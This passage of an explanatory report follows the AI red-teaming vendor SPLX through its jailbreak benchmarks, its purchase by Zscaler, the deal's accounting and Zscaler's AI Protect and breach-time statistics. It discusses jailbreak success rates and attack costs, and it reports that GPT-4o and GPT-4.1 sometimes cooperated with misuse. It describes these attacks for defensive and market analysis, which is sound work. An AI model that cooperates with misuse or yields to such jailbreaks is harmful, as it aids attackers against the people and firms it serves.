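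Newer tests by other organizations deal with this in different ways. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help with chemical weapons. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 76%. Cisco (2026) reports a separate rate for attacks spread over several messages, and 7.89% of these succeeded against even the best model it tested. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. Two of the four models it tested were broken for less than $300 each. A bank can probably use a price more easily than a percentage, because it can compare the price with what an attacker stands to gain.

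### The case for fast tests, and the lack of repeats

SPLX's approach had the advantage of speed. If a person needed five minutes per attack (an invented figure), running 1,000 attacks under three conditions would take 250 hours, more than six working weeks. SPLX published its GPT-5 results within a day of the release. A company deciding this month whether to switch models may reasonably prefer a rough comparison now to a careful one after the next model is out. The GPT-4.1 results also illustrate why companies need to test again when they change models.

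SPLX also sold products to fix the weaknesses it reported. It used Grok 4's good hardened scores to promote prompt hardening, and GPT-5's poor hardened scores to promote its guardrail. This does not make the measurements wrong, and SPLX did publish the Kimi K2 result, in which its own tool fell short. The summaries are less reliable than the tables. For instance, SPLX wrote in its Kimi K2 post that Anthropic's Claude with no prompt beat the hardened Kimi K2 on safety, but the table in that post lists Claude at 39.72 and Kimi K2 at 82.70.

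Nobody outside SplxAI appears to have repeated these tests. An exact repeat would have required the company's private list of attacks. But SplxAI published the full system prompts from the GPT-4.1 test, so other researchers could have tried their own attacks on the same fictional chatbot.

Promptfoo, another vendor, sent Grok 4 more than 1,600 probes and reported pass rates of 50% for security and access control and 24% for trust and safety. Lakera's *GPT-4.1 Risk Report* (2025) ranked GPT-4.1 fifth on Lakera's own index. The two vendors used their own attacks and scoring, so their results can't be used to confirm or refute SplxAI's numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had sometimes cooperated with misuse.

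## The sale to Zscaler and what followed, 2025–2026

Zscaler bought SPLX on October 31, 2025, seven months after the seed round, and announced the purchase three days later. Zscaler already sold security for companies' use of AI, but its strength was monitoring traffic. SPLX tested AI applications and scanned their code.

### What SPLX added

Zscaler sells subscriptions to a cloud service that sits between a company's people and the applications they use. On a traditional corporate network, a user who logs in from outside joins the network and can try to reach other machines on it, and so can an intruder with a stolen password. With Zscaler's approach, called zero trust, the user never joins the network. The service checks the user's identity, the circumstances and the company's policies, then connects the user to a single application. Chief executive Jay Chaudhry told investors in May that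 the service handles more than 500 billion transactions a day, according to LSEG's transcript of the call, *Q3 2026 Zscaler Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

This position gives Zscaler a good view of AI in use. It can block a customer's letter when an employee of the bank pastes it into a public chatbot, which SPLX's code scan would not detect. SPLX's scan could, however, find an agent that the mortgage team has written but not yet switched on, which Zscaler's traffic checks would miss because the agent sends no traffic.

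Zscaler (2025) listed four capabilities it expected to gain. It could already find public AI applications and AI running in public clouds, and SPLX would extend the search to code repositories, document-search systems and MCP servers, including privately hosted ones. SPLX would also bring automated red teaming, both during development and after launch. It would supplement Zscaler's existing guardrails with prompt hardening, a view into development environments, and a way to apply guardrails automatically to risky applications. Finally, it would help with governance, meaning compliance with AI rules and standards.

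Red teaming was the clearest addition to Zscaler's products. Zscaler described SPLX's discovery tools and guardrails as extensions of what it already had, but mentioned no red-teaming product of its own.

Kamber explained the sale in a post on the company's blog, writing that SPLX would keep its direction but gain Zscaler's "reach, infrastructure, and scale". Zscaler had far more customers, with over 9,400 in May 2026, while DNV had counted just over 20 enterprise customers for SplxAI in March 2025. Kamber also argued that companies should build AI security into their infrastructure from the start, which favors a large platform over a separate tool. His closing claim that SPLX had proved AI security "deserves its own category" fits a little awkwardly with that argument. He did not discuss the price or any other offers, or mention that he had once worked at Zscaler.

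### The price

Zscaler gave no price in its announcement. In its quarterly results on November 25, Zscaler (2025) reported spending $692.0 million on SPLX and Red Canary together. Red Canary, which monitors customers' systems for intrusions and responds to them, accounted for nearly all of that amount.

Zscaler's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US securities regulator for the quarter that ended on January 31, gives a separate figure for the purchase. Zscaler paid $40.6 million in cash for all the equity of SPLXAI Inc., the startup's legal name. That is about 4.5 times the $9 million SplxAI had raised, but the investors' returns can't be calculated from this because the size of their stakes is unknown. The price was less than five days' revenue for Zscaler, which had revenue of $788.1 million in the quarter of the purchase.

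Zscaler also granted restricted shares worth $16.6 million to certain SPLX employees who joined it. The employees earn these shares by staying, and anyone who resigned would normally lose those not yet earned. The shares therefore pay for future work, and Zscaler records them as an expense over the period in which the employees earn them. Cash and shares total $57.2 million, which is a fair measure of what Zscaler committed to the deal but overstates what it paid for the company.

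The shares soon became a weaker reason to stay. Zscaler issued about 122,000 restricted shares for SPLX and Red Canary together, worth $36.8 million in total, or roughly $300 each. By the end of April 2026 a Zscaler share was worth about $131, judging by the value of employees' other unearned stock in Zscaler's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for that quarter. Zscaler had listed the retention of SPLX employees among the risks when it announced the purchase.

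### Why the technology's value fell to $3.3 million

After an acquisition, the buyer's accountants estimate the value of each asset they can identify, such as software or customer contracts, and subtract the liabilities. The amount by which the price exceeds this net value is called goodwill.

Zscaler first valued SPLX's technology at $14.1 million, using a "benchmarking" approach, which presumably means a comparison with similar assets or deals. In the quarter ended January 31, it switched to replacement cost, an estimate of what it would cost to rebuild the technology, and cut the value to $3.3 million. Goodwill rose by $7.0 million, from $32.2 million to $39.2 million. This was less than the $10.8 million cut because the new valuation also had a tax effect.

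By this estimate, Zscaler could have rebuilt the software for about a twelfth of the cash price, but it would have needed people who knew how, and its competitors would have been selling in the meantime. Zscaler attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and "anticipated operational synergies", the benefits it expected from combining the two businesses.

That explanation is not very informative by itself, because Zscaler used the same words for Red Canary and for SquareX, a browser security company it bought in February 2026. US accounting rules also prevent a buyer from listing a workforce as a separate asset, so goodwill always includes the value of skilled staff, along with any overpayment. Comparing the three purchases is more informative.

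| Amounts in millions of dollars | SPLX | SquareX | Red Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing date | Oct. 31, 2025 | Feb. 5, 2026 | Aug. 1, 2025 |
| Cash price | 40.6 | 112.8 | 651.4 |
| Restricted shares for staff | 16.6 | 37.4 | 20.2 |
| Value of technology | 3.3 | 9.8 | 61.1 |
| Value of customer relationships and trademarks | None | None | 101.4 |
| Goodwill | 39.2 | 93.0 | 544.5 |

Technology made up 8% to 9.4% of the cash price in all three deals, so SPLX's low share was not unusual for Zscaler. The restricted shares varied much more. For every $100 in cash, Zscaler granted about $41 in restricted shares to SPLX's staff, $33 to SquareX's and only $3 to Red Canary's. These grants are better evidence that keeping the staff mattered to Zscaler, because it was paying for that separately.

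Zscaler also gave no separate value to SPLX's customers, though it valued Red Canary's customer relationships at $90.8 million. This is consistent with SPLX's high growth rates having started from a small base, but it doesn't show that SPLX had no revenue or that its customers were unhappy. Zscaler considered the revenue from its purchases, including Red Canary, too small to disclose. Because Red Canary had $127 million in annual recurring revenue by April 2026, that statement is almost no guide to SPLX's revenue.

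Replacement cost is also a poor guide to how useful the technology was to customers. If one Probe test keeps the bank from exposing its account database, the bank saves the cost of a breach, however little SPLX spent writing the code. A scanner that took five years to build and found nothing would have a high replacement cost but be worthless to the bank. The benchmarking figure would not have shown how useful the technology was either, since the price paid for a similar product mostly reflects what buyers expected from it.

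The figures for SPLX were the same in the April report. Zscaler still called them preliminary and had until October 31, 2026, to revise them.

### Red teaming as part of AI Protect

On November 25, Chaudhry said that Zscaler was integrating SPLX's technology with its other AI security products. In January 2026, Zscaler introduced AI Protect, which combines guardrails, continuous red teaming and the discovery of AI assets. The red-teaming part very likely builds on Probe, since Zscaler had recently bought SPLX for that purpose. The policy-writing tool described in SPLX's manual also links SPLX's technology to Zscaler's guardrail.

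Such a combination could help the bank fix problems faster. Suppose a red-team test shows that the support chatbot gives investment tips when a customer writes in Croatian. With separate products, someone has to read the report, write a filter rule and enter it in the guardrail. A combined product could propose the rule based on the conversations in which the chatbot failed. The bank would still need to check the rule for false alarms and test it against new attacks, as it would with a hardened prompt.

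Chaudhry told investors in May that bookings for AI Protect had passed $100 million over the previous 12 months. That figure does not measure SPLX's sales, or even mainly sales of its technology. AI Protect was only about four months old, so the total must include products that Zscaler sold before grouping them under that name. Zscaler did not own SPLX for the first five months of the period. The figure also covers discovery and guardrails, which Zscaler had before the purchase, and LSEG's transcript contains no breakdown.

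Bookings also differ from revenue because they usually count the value of signed contracts, which may run for several years. If the $100 million came from three-year contracts (an assumption, since Chaudhry gave no average length), it would bring in about $33 million a year, or roughly 1% of Zscaler's $3.5 billion in annual recurring revenue.

The customer examples have similar limits. Chaudhry described a Fortune 500 financial technology company that had signed a seven-figure deal for AI Protect. He said red teaming and guardrails had moved the customer from manual, reactive work to an automated approach, but he didn't name the company or say what the tests had found. Chief financial officer Kevin Rubin mentioned an insurance and finance company and a semiconductor manufacturer, each of which had added six new products, including AI Protect, in an eight-figure deal. These deals suggest that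 Zscaler can sell AI security to its existing customers, which was the reach Kamber wanted, but they don't show whether those customers would have bought the red teaming on its own.

Zscaler has also been changing and adding to the technology. Zscaler (2026) said in its May 26 results that a partnership with OpenAI, which gave it access to a specialized cybersecurity model, would enhance its red-teaming suite. A more capable model could improve the attacks that Probe generates. If Probe now uses one, SPLX's 2025 test results are an even weaker guide to the current product.

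In the same month, Zscaler announced plans to buy Symmetry Systems, whose "access graph" maps which people, software and AI agents can reach which data. The maps that Agentic Radar draws from code can show that a stranger's email may reach the bank's database agent. With an access graph, Zscaler could also show which accounts that agent has permission to open.

### The 16-minute figure

Also in January 2026, Zscaler's research group, ThreatLabz, published the results of test attacks on companies' AI systems. The testers found critical flaws in every system. According to Zscaler, the median time to the first critical failure was 16 minutes, and the shortest was one second. In a summary for executives in Australia and New Zealand, Zscaler wrote that 90% of the systems failed within 1 hour and 27 minutes. CIO Dive reported that the tests took place in 25 corporate environments.

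Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) says that "most enterprise AI systems can be breached in just 16 minutes". This overstates the result, because 16 minutes was the median, so only about half of the systems had failed by then. "Breached" may also be too strong, because the executives' summary describes the same 16 minutes as the time to the first critical vulnerability, and finding a weakness is not always the same as getting data out through it.

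The time to failure also depends on how fast the testers worked. Suppose all the systems were equally weak and each attack was independent. At ten attacks a minute, a median of 16 minutes would mean an even chance of success within 160 attacks, or a success rate of about 0.4% per attack. At one attack a minute, it would mean a rate of about 4%. A buyer comparing systems would therefore need the number of attempts as well as the time.

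The two published times suggest that some systems were probably much stronger than others. If all the systems had been equally weak and the attacks had come at a steady pace, 90% would have failed within about 53 minutes, but that took 87 minutes. The headline that every system had critical flaws obscures this difference.

Twenty-five environments is also a small sample. If 11% of all companies had AI systems without a critical flaw, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The sample was probably not random either. Zscaler described the tests as authorized simulations by ethical hackers, so each company had agreed to be attacked. Companies that agree may be more careful than average or have a particular reason to worry. The results are good evidence that serious flaws were common, but they don't support a precise estimate for companies in general.

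Zscaler's test results also aren't evidence about SPLX's tools. Zscaler called the tests "controlled scans" in one place and credited its red-teaming experts in another. This suggests that people worked with automated tools, but it doesn't establish which ones. The report's annual figures cover 2025, and Zscaler owned SPLX for only the last two months of that year. Even if the testers used Probe, a time to first failure would not show how many flaws they missed.

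The 16-minute median and the 90% figure from January appeared again in July 2026, in coverage of what seems to have been a different exercise. *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Zscaler had spent 90 days using models from Anthropic and OpenAI to assess dozens of companies from an attacker's point of view. Two exercises with different methods would be unlikely to produce the same pair of numbers, so Zscaler or the article probably repeated them from the earlier tests.

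The July findings that appear to be new concern companies' wider defenses. Every company had AI in use without proper controls, and 90% had remote-access equipment exposed to the internet. In 53% of companies, internet-facing systems had flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to exploit. The models succeeded mostly by combining existing weaknesses that might each look minor. Deepen Desai, Zscaler's chief security officer, said companies were putting AI tools online with "no login, no identity check, no real oversight".

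This shows a limit of the kind of testing SPLX sold. Even if the bank hardened its chatbot's system prompt until Probe found almost nothing, an attacker could still get in through an AI tool that another department had left open to the internet. An inventory of its AI tools would help more here than more jailbreak attempts. Desai recommended regular AI red teaming alongside tighter access controls and better monitoring. Zscaler sells much of this, although he also said many companies could make the improvements with what they already had.

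### CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Zscaler

SPLX's technology may soon have another owner. On November 23, 2026, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced an agreement to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in stock, about a thousand times what Zscaler paid for SPLX. The companies expect to complete the deal between August 1, 2027, and January 31, 2028 (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal*). Zscaler remains a separate company until then. Chaudhry is due to keep running the business afterwards and join CrowdStrike's board.

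The offer was worth about $260 per Zscaler share when the companies announced it, 34% above the previous closing price. For SPLX employees who still hold restricted shares, that would recover much of the value lost by April. The final amount will depend on CrowdStrike's share price, because Zscaler's shareholders are to receive CrowdStrike stock instead of cash.
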